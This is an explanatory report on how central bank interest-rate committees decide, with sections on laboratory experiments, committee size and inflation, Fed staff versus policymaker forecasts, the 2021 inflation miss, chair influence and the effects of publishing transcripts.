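The laboratory groups needed no more data than individuals before they responded, while Israel's central bank became less active under a committee. The consensus model can explain both results. The Princeton students shared a goal, so they had no reason to prefer different rates once they agreed on what the data meant. In the model, the inaction range disappears when members have no lasting differences. This would also explain why requiring unanimity hardly slowed the groups down.

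Real committee members can disagree even when they share a goal. Everyone at the Fed's meeting on March 15 wanted to limit the damage from the pandemic, but Mester and Clarida disagreed about whether it was riskier to use up the remaining rate cuts or to save them. The students' scoring formula ruled out such a dispute, and the experimenter paused the game until they agreed, but nobody can pause a real economy.

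A real committee may leave its rate unchanged whether dissenters want a cut or a rise. In January 2026 the Fed kept its rate at 3.50–3.75% over a dissent in favour of a cut, as MNI's *Fed Review* (2026) reported. In the October 2026 decision described earlier, it held the rate at 3.75–4% while two dissenters wanted a rise. A single governor might have made the same choices, but the model predicts that a committee will hold its rate under these conditions.

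The two kinds of study also measure different things. Blinder and Morgan counted the quarters until the first response to a shock. Ruge-Murcia and Riboni measured how often the rate changed and by how much, but not how long the response took. A central bank that rarely changes its rate can still respond promptly to the events that matter.

Like real committees, the London laboratory committees changed rates much less than individuals did, although their members shared a goal and decided by median vote. Some of the caution of real committees may therefore come from voting itself, which would cancel out extreme opinions even if nobody disagreed about goals or insisted on consensus.

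## Do real committees make better decisions?

Outside the laboratory, the evidence that committees set interest rates more accurately than single governors is weak. Inflation has tended to be lower under a medium-sized committee than under one person, but this pattern depends on a few reforms that often changed other things too. Fed policymakers have at best slightly improved on their staff's forecasts, and in 2021 they together underestimated the coming inflation.

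### Committee size and the level of inflation

Nobody can score a real central bank against a perfect strategy, as Blinder and Morgan scored their students. Economists instead check whether inflation is lower or steadier where more people decide. Berger and Nitsch (2010), in *Too Many Cooks?*, did this for 33 central banks between 1960 and 2006, using an equation of this form:

inflation next year = a + b × size + c × size² + controls + country effect + year effect

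Size is the number of people in the body that legally sets the interest rate, and a single governor counts as one. The country effect removes everything about a country that stays the same over time, and the year effect removes whatever affected all countries at once, such as an oil shock. The estimate therefore depends on how a country's inflation changed when its number of decision-makers changed.

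When Berger and Nitsch included the square of committee size in their regression, they found a U-shaped relationship between size and inflation. Without that term, size made no measurable difference. Inflation was lowest with five members, about two percentage points lower than with a single governor, in a sample where it averaged 8%. It was higher under committees of ten or more than under a single governor.

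A curve of this kind is symmetrical, so if five is the best size, a committee of nine, like the Bank of England's, must look about as bad as a single governor. But when Berger and Nitsch dropped the country effects, and so also compared countries with one another, the best size rose to nine. A medium-sized committee does better than a single governor under both methods, but the results for a committee of nine conflict.

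Berger and Nitsch also tried to separate the effect of committees from that of the reforms that often came with them, by controlling for central bank independence and for having and meeting a numerical target. The U shape remained, though it was slightly weaker and the sample shrank by about half. Their measure of independence takes only two values, so it would miss a reform that made an already independent bank more independent.

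Few countries in the sample ever had a single governor, so the two-point benefit depends on a handful of changes. One was Britain's in 1997, which also took the decision away from a politician, although Berger and Nitsch describe it as taking decisions away from the governor. A government determined to reduce inflation might create a committee and control its own spending in the same few years. Berger and Nitsch tried to deal with this by using past committee sizes to predict later changes, and got similar results, but past sizes may reflect the same political choices.

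Low inflation is also an imperfect measure of accuracy, because a central bank that kept inflation below its target and left people out of work would look successful in this study. Berger and Nitsch found the same U shape for the variability of inflation, which comes closer to measuring accuracy, but they did not examine how well committees stabilised output or employment.

### Committee size and the stability of inflation

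Erhart, Lehment and Vasquez Paz (2010), in *Monetary policy committee size and inflation volatility*, doubt that the number of decision-makers should affect average inflation, because a committee with a target does not usually change it when it gains a member. They expected a badly sized committee to respond poorly to shocks, which would make inflation less stable. They measured how far inflation strayed from its trend in 75 countries between 2000 and 2005.

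One study found that, after adjusting for average inflation, income and openness to trade, inflation was more volatile in countries with fewer than five people setting monetary policy than in countries with exactly five. Having more than five made no significant difference. If inflation in a country with five had a standard deviation of 1 percentage point around its trend, the estimated figure for a similar country with fewer would be about 1.9 points.

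The estimate is also fragile. Erhart and colleagues mark it as significant at the 5% level, but their t-statistic of 1.95 gives a p-value of about 5.6% on the usual two-sided test. Small committees look worse only after the adjustments. In the unadjusted data, the standard deviation of inflation averaged 0.95 points in the ten countries with fewer than five deciders and 1.13 points in the nine with exactly five. The five-member group also includes Ecuador, which adopted the US dollar in 2000 and so no longer ran its own monetary policy.

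Six of the ten countries had a single governor. The figures for three of them show how much single-governor countries differed:

| Country | Who set the rate, 2000–2005 | Standard deviation of inflation around its trend |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | Single governor | 0.50 points |
| Israel | Single governor | 1.21 points |
| Madagascar | Single governor | 2.27 points |
| United Kingdom | Nine-member committee | 0.49 points |
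| United States | Twelve-member committee | 0.50 points |

In a footnote, Erhart and colleagues report the most relevant test for comparing committees with individuals. They checked whether having a single governor was linked to more volatile inflation, and found no significant effect. Only six countries had a single governor, so the test could easily have missed a moderate advantage for committees.

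Erhart and colleagues cannot separate the effect of committee size from that of inflation targeting, because they tried each in their equation without the other but never included both together. They also did not control for legal independence. They did adjust for average inflation, but if committees lower average inflation, as Berger and Nitsch found, this adjustment removes part of the benefit they were trying to measure.

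### Do policymakers improve on their staff's forecasts?

Forecasts allow a more precise test, because everyone eventually learns what inflation and unemployment were. The Fed's staff economists prepare a forecast that policymakers can see before they make their own. Christina and David Romer asked in 2008 whether someone who already had the staff's forecast would gain anything from the committee's. The idea can be written as:

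outcome = a + b × staff forecast + c × committee forecast + error

If the policymakers had used all the staff's information and added some of their own, c would be close to one and b close to zero. The Romers found the reverse, for both inflation and unemployment. So if the staff predicted inflation of 2% and the committee predicted 2.5%, the best prediction was close to 2%. *A defence of the FOMC* (Ellison and Sargent, 2009) summarises further findings that the staff made smaller errors and that differences between the two forecasts helped explain the Fed's subsequent interest rate decisions. The committee therefore seems to have acted on its own less accurate forecasts.

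The Romers suggested that the staff present the options with a forecast for each, and that the committee's role be to choose among them, "not to debate the likely outcome of a given policy". In an interview with the Minneapolis Fed, Christina Romer cautioned that the result was a first pass at the topic using limited data.

Ellison and Sargent replied that the Romers had compared two different kinds of forecast, since the staff predicted what was most likely, while policymakers who distrusted the staff's model described a worst case. A policy designed for the worst case should work tolerably well under many models. One objection is that the committee tended to predict lower unemployment than the staff, which looks optimistic. Ellison and Sargent answered that low unemployment combined with high inflation can be a sign of lasting trouble.

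Their model shows that worst-case thinking could have produced the Romers' results, but not that it did. It also treats the committee as one person, so a single governor could think the same way. The defence doesn't fit the Fed's current forecasts well either, because each policymaker gives the most likely path for the economy under the policy they consider appropriate, according to the Chicago Fed's *Forecasting Inflation During the Pandemic* (2025). Policymakers' forecasts may therefore differ from the staff's partly because they assume different interest rates.

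Later studies are kinder to the committee:

- Binder and Wetzel (2018), in *The FOMC versus the staff, revisited*, found that policymakers had improved on the staff's forecasts in more recent years, especially when conditions were bad or uncertain.
- Brookings' *The Fed staff forecast vs. the median FOMC forecast* compared 142 pairs of forecasts made between 2007 and 2017. The committee's median and the staff were almost equally accurate, and their errors were highly correlated.
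- Filippou, Mitchell and Nguyen (2023), in *The FOMC versus the Staff*, analysed what policymakers said in almost 40 years of meetings. Their discussion of risks added information to the staff's forecasts, mainly about unusually good or bad outcomes for growth and unemployment.

The last finding matters because a single number leaves out much of what a committee discusses. A member who says a recession has become more likely may not change the median forecast, but can still give colleagues a reason to cut rates.

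### If members mostly add noise

If the Romers' original result still held, and policymakers mostly added noise to good staff forecasts, a country would improve its forecasts more by hiring better economists than by adding voting members. The committee would still have to decide how much unemployment to risk to bring inflation down, which is not a forecasting question.

However, the result would not favour a single governor. If each policymaker changed the staff's forecast by an independent random amount with a variance of 1, a single governor would add 1 to the variance of the forecast error, while the average of 19 policymakers would add about 0.05.

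The Fed's policymakers tended to depart from the staff's forecasts in the same direction, so averaging their views could not cancel out those departures. In the Brookings comparison, their median forecast for overall inflation was higher than the staff's 75% of the time and lower only 1% of the time.

Private forecasters also make many of the same errors as the Fed's staff. In *Fed's forecasting edge ebbed prepandemic, persisted in downside inflation surprises*, Chudik and Martínez García compared 318 inflation forecasts by the staff with the consensus of private forecasters. The mean squared error was 1.63 for the staff, 1.58 for the private forecasters, and 1.54 for the average of the two forecasts. If the errors had been unrelated and unbiased, averaging would have cut the mean squared error to about 0.80. The small improvement implies a correlation of about 0.92 between the errors. A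 committee whose members were as similar as these two sources would gain very little from pooling their forecasts.

### How the Fed missed the inflation of 2021

In December 2020 the median Fed policymaker expected core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, to be 1.8% in 2021 and 1.9% in 2022. It was 4.5% and 4.7%. FA Magazine's *Why Did Almost Nobody See Inflation Coming?* reports that none of the 18 policymakers expected inflation above 2.5% in 2021. If each had been equally likely to guess too high or too low, independently of the others, the chance of all 18 guessing too low would have been one in 262,144.

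The staff made the same kind of mistake. Peneva, Rudd and Villar (2025), in *Retrospective on the Federal Reserve Board Staff’s Inflation Forecast Errors since 2019*, reconstruct what the staff knew at each point. The basic model that the staff used before the pandemic was roughly:

inflation = α × last period's inflation + (1 − α) × trend + effect of unemployment + supply shocks

The staff assumed that the trend, about 1.75% in early 2021, would stay stable whatever happened to inflation. If α were 0.5 and there were no new shocks, inflation of 3.5% would fall to 2.6% in the next period and 2.2% in the one after. Anyone using such a model would expect high inflation to fade mostly on its own, unless they also expected further shocks.

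For several months, the data seemed consistent with a temporary rise in inflation. Vehicles and travel accounted for more than 70% of the acceleration in prices between March and June 2021, and temporary factors could explain both. Monthly core inflation then fell from about 0.55% to 0.25% over the summer. The staff thought the worst was over, but the monthly rate climbed back to about 0.45% by the end of the year. They raised their inflation forecast for 2021 from 2.2% in March to 3.1% in July and 4.0% in October, which was still too low.

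The Chicago Fed compared the committee's forecasts with surveys of private economists. The table shows the average size of the errors in predicting the next year's core inflation, in percentage points. Primary dealers are the financial firms that trade directly with the New York Fed.

| | Forecasts made 2011–2019 | Forecasts made 2020–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Fed policymakers' median | 0.28 | 1.39 |
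| Primary dealers | 0.36 | 1.46 |
| Professional forecasters | 0.34 | 1.54 |

The policymakers' errors may be slightly smaller only because they made their forecasts last. In *Why the Fed's Published Inflation Forecasts Are Meaningless*, Benn Steil of the Council on Foreign Relations says that the committee has been systematically less accurate than the private sector. The Chicago Fed's figures do not support that claim for 2011–2023.

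Ordinary households began to expect higher inflation as soon as the pandemic started, while professional forecasters expected lower inflation. The Chicago Fed found that households were more accurate than professionals in 2020–24, even after allowing for their habit of always expecting higher inflation. Before the pandemic, households had been much less accurate, so a committee that followed them would have done worse in most years. But their success shows that people who thought about prices differently did not all make the same mistake.

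### How the Fed and the Bank of England voted

The Fed kept its rate near zero throughout 2021 without a dissent. The first came in March 2022, when James Bullard of the St. Louis Fed wanted the first rise to be 50 basis points instead of 25 (Lacker 2024, *Changing Governance Practices Seem to Have Reduced the Diversity of Views*).

The Bank of England's committee voted unanimously in September 2021 to hold its rate at 0.1%. In November it voted 7–2 to hold it again, according to the Bank of England's *Bank Rate maintained at 0.1%* (2021). Central Banking's *BoE surprises with rate hold as inflation forecasts reach 5%* identifies the dissenters as Dave Ramsden, a deputy governor, and Michael Saunders, an outside member. Both wanted to raise the rate to 0.25%. The Cyprus Mail's *Bank of England wrong foots markets, keeps rates on hold* (2021) reported that three members also voted to scale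 back bond purchases, and that governor Andrew Bailey called the day's announcement "a very close call".

Six weeks later, the committee voted 8–1 for the rise that Ramsden and Saunders had wanted (Bank of England, *Bank Rate increased to 0.25%*, 2021). The Fed began raising rates three months after that. The European Central Bank first raised its rate in July 2022, although its president, Christine Lagarde, had said in November 2021 that a rise in 2022 was very unlikely.

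The Bank of England's more individualistic committee therefore acted somewhat sooner, but it is hard to attribute this to open voting. Britain faced different energy prices and labour shortages, and its inflation still went above 11% in 2022. The episode shows that committees can be badly wrong together. It does not show that a single governor would have done better, because all three central banks had committees and single governors were by then too rare to provide a useful comparison.

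Votes are also a weaker measure of disagreement at the Fed than at the Bank of England. Meade (2005) found that Fed policymakers voiced more disagreement in meetings than their official votes showed. The rate of dissent at the Bank of England averaged 17% in the years after mid-1998, which was higher than at the Fed. A unanimous Fed vote in 2021 might therefore have hidden some doubts. Lacker, a former president of the Richmond Fed, notes that few policymakers expressed different views in speeches or interviews either.

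### Was it groupthink?

Groupthink means that members stop questioning a shared view because they want to agree or feel pressure to. Members can also agree because they drew the same conclusion from the same evidence, and a voting record makes it hard to tell which happened. A committee with groupthink needs members who are free to object, but if the members share a faulty model, the committee needs other models.

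Lacker believes that the range of views at the Fed narrowed after about 2010. Dissents fell from 0.73 per meeting under Ben Bernanke to 0.31 under Jerome Powell. Lacker suggests that the Board of Governors became more involved in choosing the presidents of the regional Fed banks, and may have steered the choice towards people who shared its views. In 2009, just over half of the presidents had published several academic papers in monetary economics or macroeconomics. By late 2021, all but two of them had left, and no president appointed after 2011 had a similar record.

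Lacker calls these explanations conjectures. They also cannot explain why investors and private economists, whom the Board did not appoint, made the same mistake. Laarits and colleagues give another reason to doubt these explanations. They find that Fed policymakers hold different beliefs about how the economy works, including how strongly inflation responds to unemployment, and that these beliefs affect their forecasts. If so, the committee did have some differing views, but the differences were too small to lead anyone to predict the inflation that came.

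People outside the Fed made similar errors, but they may have been copying the Fed, so their errors do not fully excuse it. The economist Davis argues that the Fed's models and stories about the economy influence people beyond it, and that pressure to conform harms decisions inside it. Davis also thinks the Fed had an incentive to play down models in which the public might lose faith in its inflation target, because using one would mean questioning its own credibility.

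The Daily Economy's *The Fed Has a Groupthink Problem. Warsh Can Fix It* rejects the idea that policymakers deferred to the staff because its forecasts were the best available, arguing that the forecasts were poor. But before the pandemic the staff had been about as accurate as private forecasters, so relying on its forecasts was reasonable. The mistake was to rely on them so heavily in conditions in which the model had never been used. Peneva and colleagues acknowledge that the staff did not fully understand why inflation had been so stable since the mid-1990s, and so could not tell whether it would remain stable.

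The delay also had causes besides a poor forecast. In August 2020 the Fed adopted a strategy that put more weight on employment, and it then gave guidance about how long rates would stay low. Eggertsson and Kohn (2023) examine how far these commitments delayed the Fed's response in *The Inflation Surge of the 2020s*, and conclude that they contributed to the surge in inflation. A committee that has promised to wait may be slow even after its members recognise the danger. A single governor could make the same promise but might find it easier to abandon, with no one else to persuade.

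The staff have since added new data on shortages and adjusted their models, though they continued to underestimate inflation until late 2022. Warsh has moved to end guidance about future rates. Dissent has also returned, and Kitco's *Early dissents versus Fed chief Warsh are the most since 1970* (2026) describes the opposition as unusually strong for a new chair. More dissent will improve decisions only if the dissenters are right often enough and their colleagues listen. Ramsden and Saunders were right to want a rise in November 2021, but the one member who opposed the December rise from 0.1% was wrong.

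## How do size, the chair and publicity change a committee's decisions?

In Blinder and Morgan's Berkeley experiment, groups of eight did only slightly better than groups of four, and appointing a leader made no measurable difference. Real chairs have much more power than the student leaders had, but it is hard to tell how often they lead their committees rather than follow them. After Fed policymakers learned that the public would eventually read what they said in meetings, they challenged the chair less often, but newer members seem to have prepared more.

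### The Berkeley experiment

Blinder and Morgan ran the interest-rate game again at the University of California, Berkeley, with 252 students in 42 sessions. Half the sessions had a group of four and half had a group of eight. The group had a leader in 22 of the 42 sessions.

Each session lasted about 90 minutes. The students played 12 games alone, 12 as a group and 12 alone again. For the group games they gathered around a large screen, talked as much as they liked and decided by majority vote.

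The leader was the student with the highest score in the first 12 games. Leaders controlled the mouse, reported the group's decision to the experimenter and broke ties. The groups had even numbers of members so that ties were possible. Leaders also earned double points during group play, because the head of a real committee usually has more at stake than its other members.

Groups averaged 86.6 points and individuals 81.1, a gap of 5.5 points that was almost twice as large as at Princeton. Both waited about 3.3 quarters after the shock before changing the interest rate, so groups were again no slower.

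As at Princeton, practice explains part of this gap. Individuals averaged about 77 points before the group games and 85 after them, so groups beat practised individuals by only about two points.

### Four members or eight?

The groups of eight scored 2.3 points more than the groups of four, but they also happened to have slightly better players. After Blinder and Morgan adjusted for the members' average solo scores, the difference was 1.3 points, with a p-value of 0.08, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 8% of the time. A larger group is also more likely to include an exceptionally good player. When they adjusted for the best member's score as well, the difference fell to 1.0 point, with a p-value of 0.12.

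Larger groups were no faster than smaller ones, and their first move was no more likely to be in the right direction. They made 0.27 fewer rate changes per game, from an average of about 2.25. But each change lowered the score for a game by only half a point, so making fewer changes accounts for less than 0.14 of their 1.3-point advantage. Unless the rest was luck, the larger groups must also have chosen slightly better rates.

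Blinder and Morgan suggest that the best committee size might be about six, which would make groups of four and eight almost equally bad, or that four and eight are too close to show much difference. They also point out that members of a real committee can specialise, while the students all did the same job.

Another possible reason is that the members of a group shared many of their mistakes. Suppose each member's estimate of the right interest rate has an error variance of 1, and the errors of any two members have a correlation of ρ. If a group of n members sets the average of their estimates, the variance of its error is:

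variance = ρ + (1 − ρ) / n

If members' errors are independent (ρ = 0), doubling the group from four to eight halves the variance, from 0.25 to 0.125. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the same doubling reduces the variance only from 0.85 to 0.825, and adding more members cannot bring it below 0.8.

*Monetary Policy Committees and the Benefits of Deliberation* (Gerlach-Kristen, 2003) shows how much a committee could gain if its members' errors were independent. The simulated policymakers see inflation and the effect of interest rates imperfectly, and each makes their own errors. The table gives the average squared gap between the rate they set and the ideal rate.

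| Who sets the rate | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| One policymaker | 0.0070 |
| Ten members who vote without talking | 0.0045 |
| Ten members who talk but communicate imperfectly, then vote | 0.0022 |
| Ten members who share everything they know | 0.0017 |

Voting alone removes about a third of the single policymaker's error, and imperfect discussion followed by a vote removes more than two-thirds. If members share everything they know, errors shrink quickly as the committee grows. Real policymakers mostly read the same statistics, as the London students did, so their gains should be smaller.

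Real committees are usually larger than the group of five that Blinder and Morgan used at Princeton. The two economists cite a 2007 survey in which the average and median size were both about seven, and report that committees ranged from three to 21 members. Odd numbers were much more common than even ones, probably because they make ties less likely. The economist Anne Sibert concluded in 2006 that five was the best size.

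The evidence does not clearly favour five members over seven. Berger and Nitsch found the lowest inflation at five members with one method and at nine with another. In the formula above, with a correlation of 0.8, going from five members to seven lowers the variance from 0.84 to about 0.83. This small gain could easily disappear if a larger committee left each member less time to speak or less reason to prepare.

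A country may still want a large committee for reasons other than accuracy. The Fed's committee includes the heads of 12 regional banks, and the European Central Bank's includes the governors of the euro area's national central banks. Cutting either to five would leave most regions or countries without a seat.

### Why the student leaders made no difference

After Blinder and Morgan adjusted for members' ability, groups with leaders scored 0.16 points lower than groups without them, with a standard error of 0.74. The true effect could plausibly range from a loss of about 1.7 points to a gain of about 1.3. The experiment therefore rules out a large benefit from this kind of leader, but not a benefit as big as the one estimated for doubling the group's size. Leaders also had no clear effect on speed, accuracy or how much the students learned.

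The leaders were better players than the rest of their group and had outscored them by 10.8 points in the first 12 games, though some of that gap was luck. Students' scores before and after group play had a correlation of 0.45, so perhaps five points of the gap would have lasted. Yet the average skill of all the members predicted a group's score better than the leader's skill did.

The leaders had few ways to use their skill. Ties were rare, so their casting vote seldom mattered. Everyone could speak freely, and a confident student could take charge of a group with no official leader. Blinder and Morgan had also chosen leaders for their skill at the game, but the psychological research they cite suggests that groups gain more from a leader who encourages others to speak openly.

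The students also had little need for a leader. As at Princeton, they had no disputes over goals to settle. They faced no financial crisis, and 90 minutes was too short for a leader to earn the trust of strangers.

A central bank chair often proposes the decision that others must accept or reject. The chair can also speak to members before the meeting, has better access to the bank's staff and works with the same colleagues for years. The Berkeley leaders had none of these advantages. Their results give reason not to assume that a committee will improve if its best forecaster runs the meeting, but they provide almost no evidence about a chair who controls the agenda.

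### How powerful are real chairs?

Chairs almost never lose votes. Alan Greenspan never lost one in more than 18 years leading the Fed's committee, and neither did Arthur Burns, its chair from 1970 to 1978. Claussen and colleagues report that by spring 2010 the chair had never been on the losing side in 201 meetings at the Bank of Japan or 98 at Sweden's Riksbank.

The Bank of England is the exception, but its governor lost only two votes in 157 meetings, both under Mervyn King. According to Blinder and Morgan, King allowed himself to be outvoted partly to show that the majority really did decide. Members dissented at 93 of those meetings, so a governor who was as likely as any of the other eight members to be in the minority would have lost about ten times or more, rather than twice.

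A voting record like this does not prove that chairs get what they want. A chair may share the view of the median member, or may propose only what the majority will accept. Economists therefore use transcripts to find out which rate each member preferred, and compare those preferences with the decision. The idea can be written in simplified form as:

committee's rate = w × chair's preferred rate + (1 − w) × average of the others' preferred rates

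Henry Chappell, Rob Roy McGregor and Todd Vermilyea studied the Fed under Burns and estimated that the chair's views counted about as much as those of the 18 other members combined. In the equation, w would be about 0.5, and each of the other members would have less than 3% of the weight. If Burns wanted a rate of 6% and the others wanted 5% on average, the committee would choose about 5.5%.

Howes, Dordal i Carreras and colleagues (2023), in *How Monetary Policy Is Made*, studied 268 Fed meetings between 1966 and 1990. At least two research assistants read each transcript and noted which interest rate every participant wanted and why. The economists made the final classifications, then estimated how closely the committee's decision followed each person's preference.

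When the chair wanted a rate change one percentage point larger, the committee's change was more than 0.8 points larger. The figure was about half that for the other governors in Washington, and lower still for the regional bank presidents. Whether a regional president had a vote that year made little difference.

These figures cannot all measure influence, because six governors with an influence of 0.4 each would together account for more than the whole decision. When unemployment jumps, almost everyone wants a lower rate and the committee usually cuts, so even a member everyone ignored would seem to have some influence. The gap between the chair and the others is more informative than the size of any one figure.

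Even that gap could exaggerate the chair's power. The economist Gary Richardson, the Fed's first official historian, suggests that in the weeks or months before a vote, chairs work out what their colleagues will accept and adjust their own position to build a consensus (KSMU, 2026).

Suppose a chair privately wants a rate of 4.50% but learns that the committee will not go above 4.25%. The chair proposes 4.25% and wins. The transcript shows the committee adopting the chair's proposal in full, although the chair had already given up a quarter of a percentage point.

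Riboni and Ruge-Murcia reach a similar conclusion from their bargaining model, in which the chair only makes proposals that will pass. They conclude that even an able or forceful chair cannot stray far from the median member's view. Chairs may therefore have less power than their success in passing proposals suggests, although a chair who chooses among the acceptable proposals still has more power than an ordinary member.

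Chairs may also benefit because members who dissent openly tend to have less influence afterwards. Howes and colleagues found that a member whose preferred rate was a full percentage point away from the decision was only about six percentage points more likely to dissent than one who agreed with it. For each dissent in the previous four meetings, the committee's decisions tracked that member's preferences almost 20% less closely.

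Howes and colleagues interpret this as punishment, but they note that members may instead dissent when they see the committee moving away from them, in which case they had lost their influence before they voted. Chairs differ in how much dissent they face. Members were almost 12 percentage points more likely to dissent under William Miller, who briefly led the Fed in the late 1970s, than under William McChesney Martin, its chair until 1970.

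### Should the chair have more weight?

Claussen and colleagues argue that the chair's view should usually count for more than one ordinary vote, because the chair has better access to the staff's work. Letting the chair make the proposal is one way to give that view extra weight, though the other members can still vote the proposal down.

A weight as large as Burns seems to have had is harder to justify. If all 19 members made independent errors, one member should get half the weight only if that person's error variance were one-eighteenth of a typical colleague's. The chair would not need such a large advantage if the other 18 shared most of their errors, because their average would then be little better than one person's estimate. But a chair who relies on the same staff would probably share those errors too.

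The case for a strong chair depends on whether the chair knows something the other members do not, or can get them to say things they would otherwise keep to themselves. Studies of influence cannot settle this, because they measure whose view prevailed, not whether it was right.

### The Fed's forgotten transcripts

Fed staff had recorded the committee's meetings since the 1970s to help write the minutes. Members believed the staff erased the tapes afterwards. The staff did record over them, but first typed up the discussions and archived the transcripts.

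Most members learned about the archive in a conference call on October 15, 1993, when Congress was pressing the Fed to be more open. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay. It formally extended the policy to future meetings only in February 1995, but from November 1993 members had good reason to expect that the public would eventually read what they said.

This let economists compare discussions that the speakers had believed were private with later ones in which many of the same people knew they were speaking for the record. The timing of the change was largely unrelated to how well the committee was working, because the Fed's reason for making it was not dissatisfaction with its discussions.

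Greenspan had opposed publishing transcripts, warning Congress that people would stop testing half-formed ideas and that the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Economists call this risk "conformity". Members who want outsiders to think well of them may avoid taking a position alone, because a lone mistake is more embarrassing than a shared one. But publicity can also encourage members to prepare, since they don't want to look ignorant in a published transcript.

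Newer members should respond more strongly in both ways, because outsiders know less about their ability and each remark can affect their reputation more.

### Did members challenge Greenspan less?

In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), Ellen Meade and David Stasavage studied Fed meetings from 1989 to 1997. Greenspan proposed an interest rate, the other participants gave their opinions, and the voting members then voted. Meade and Stasavage recorded whether each participant disagreed with the proposal during the discussion, and compared the years before and after the discovery.

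Participants were less likely to voice disagreement after 1993, even after adjusting for economic conditions and the Fed's inflation forecasts. In a working paper with the same title, Meade and Stasavage (2004) found that they were also less likely to voice disagreement about the "bias", the committee's signal of which way rates might move next.

Meade and Stasavage also checked the formal votes, which the Fed published both before and after 1993, and found no change in dissent. It became less common for members to object to a proposal during the discussion and then vote for it. We would expect both results if members were responding to the release of the transcripts.

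The check on votes could have missed a moderate change, because formal dissents were rare throughout the period. Greenspan's reputation may also have grown for reasons other than publicity, making colleagues more willing to defer to him in discussion. A simple comparison of the periods before and after 1993 cannot separate this from the effect of publicity.

### Newcomers and veterans

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, dealt with this problem by comparing newer and more experienced members at the same meetings. Everyone at a meeting faced the same economy and the same chair, so anything that affected them all equally cancels out. For each measure of how members spoke, the equation was:

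measure = member effect + meeting effect + a × experience + b × experience × after 1993

Experience is the number of years a person had worked in the Federal Reserve System. The member effect accounts for lasting differences between people, and b measures how the effect of experience changed after the discovery. The main comparison covers 1989 to 1997 and includes the 19 people who were on the committee at the time of the change.

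To measure what members talked about, Hansen and colleagues used a computer program that sorts words into topics by how often they occur together. They applied it to all the meetings of Greenspan's tenure and chose 40 topics, such as inflation, trade and commodity prices. They also counted words, questions and numbers.

The clearest sign of preparation came in the part of the meeting where members describe the economy. After 1993, a newcomer's use of numbers rose by 4.2 per meeting relative to that of a colleague with 20 more years of experience. That is about half the average of 8.3 numbers that members used before the change. Newcomers also brought up a wider range of topics than veterans.

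Later in the meeting, when members respond to the chair's proposal, newcomers became more cautious. Relative to veterans, they made fewer statements and asked fewer questions than before. They also kept to a narrower set of topics, and their wording became less like that of members who disagreed with Greenspan.

This last result depends on the measure of disagreement. When Hansen and colleagues used Meade and Stasavage's record of who had objected, the difference between newcomers and veterans was in the expected direction but not statistically significant. The evidence for conformity is therefore weaker than the evidence that newcomers spoke differently.

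To weigh better preparation against conformity, Hansen and colleagues measured members' influence by how much the topics they raised reappeared in other members' later remarks. Influence over an influential colleague counted for more. After 1993, newcomers gained influence relative to veterans, both over the committee as a whole and over Greenspan at the following meeting. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the benefit of preparation was probably at least as large as the harm from conformity.

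They also tested for changes at a false date, October 1990, and found no similar pattern. This makes it less likely that newcomers were already changing in the same way before the discovery. But a topic that colleagues take up may not improve the decision, and a member can quote more numbers by asking the staff for them.

### Did publicity make members more accurate?

*Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) tries to estimate accuracy directly. In its model of Fed deliberations from 1970 to 2008, the economy needs either looser or tighter policy at each meeting, and each member has imperfect information about which. Members also have their own leanings and want outsiders to think them competent.

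Overall, members were more likely to recommend the right policy when outsiders could see each member's recommendation and not only the committee's decision. Publicity helped when the economy needed looser policy but did harm when it needed tighter policy. The main benefit was that members held back their usual bias towards high or low rates in order to appear competent.

Publicity increased conformity among the governors in Washington and decreased it among the regional presidents. Open disagreement can therefore fall in the committee as a whole even when one group of members has become more independent.

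These estimates depend heavily on the model, because nobody has a list of the correct decisions for those 38 years. Iaryczower and colleagues infer what the economy needed partly from how members behaved. Their results give good reason to doubt that less disagreement means worse decisions, but they do not measure accuracy directly.

### Moving the debate elsewhere

Publishing what happens in a meeting may simply lead members to talk before it. *Transparency and Pre-meetings* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2006) models a committee of three members who each receive a good or bad signal about a proposed rate change. In the model, able members always read the economy correctly and the others guess, so agreement makes the whole committee look more able.

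Secrecy can distort decisions in this model. Suppose each member has a 50% chance of being able, and the committee is supposed to change the rate only if all three signals are good. If it changes the rate, the public infers that the members agreed and raises its estimate of the chance that any one of them is able to 64%. Leaving the rate alone lowers that estimate to 46%, because the members may have disagreed. Members who care enough about their reputation may therefore change the rate when only two signals are good.

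A public meeting removes this temptation by revealing any disagreement, but it also gives members a reason to settle their differences beforehand. If all three can meet privately, the result is the same as under secrecy. If one is left out, the others decide with less information, and the public would usually be better off with a closed meeting that everyone attends.

The Fed avoids private meetings of the whole committee, but it allows conversations between individuals. Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, recalled that Greenspan, as chair, visited each governor in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. Private talks could therefore explain some of the decline in open disagreement.

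Informal talks with Greenspan probably do not explain all of what Hansen and colleagues found. The regional presidents worked in other cities and had fewer chances for such talks, yet the main results became stronger when the researchers left out the other Washington governors.

### Named votes or a tally?

A central bank can publish its votes without publishing its discussions. It can name the members on each side, as the Fed and the Bank of England do, or give only a tally such as 5–4. The European Central Bank does not publish its votes in either form.

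The Fed was already publishing named votes when the transcripts were discovered, so the discovery does not test the effect of naming votes. The nearest evidence is the model by Iaryczower and colleagues, but it compares seeing every member's recommendation with seeing only the decision, and a vote tally falls somewhere between the two.

If a committee publishes only the tally of its votes, outsiders know how divided it was but not whom to credit or blame. Suppose a committee of nine votes 5–4 and the majority is wrong. Someone who has seen only the tally knows that each member had a four in nine chance of being right, while someone who has seen the names knows who was. Publishing only the tally should therefore give members less reason to prepare than publishing names would, but also less reason to hide an unpopular view. When the vote is unanimous, the two are equivalent, since a tally of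 9–0 reveals how everyone voted.

A count of how many committee members wanted a higher or lower interest rate may be almost as useful for predicting rates as a record of how each member voted. Gerlach-Kristen cites studies of the Bank of England and the Riksbank in which the distribution of votes helped to forecast later rate changes.

Recording votes by name matters more for accountability. Without names, a legislature deciding whether to reappoint a member cannot check how that member voted. Names also let researchers see whether certain kinds of member are more often right.

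### What can outside members add?

Outside members may bring different ideas and depend less on the governor, but they also tend to know less about the staff's work. Claussen and colleagues note that although ordinary members may have a small staff of their own, the chair generally has far more help.

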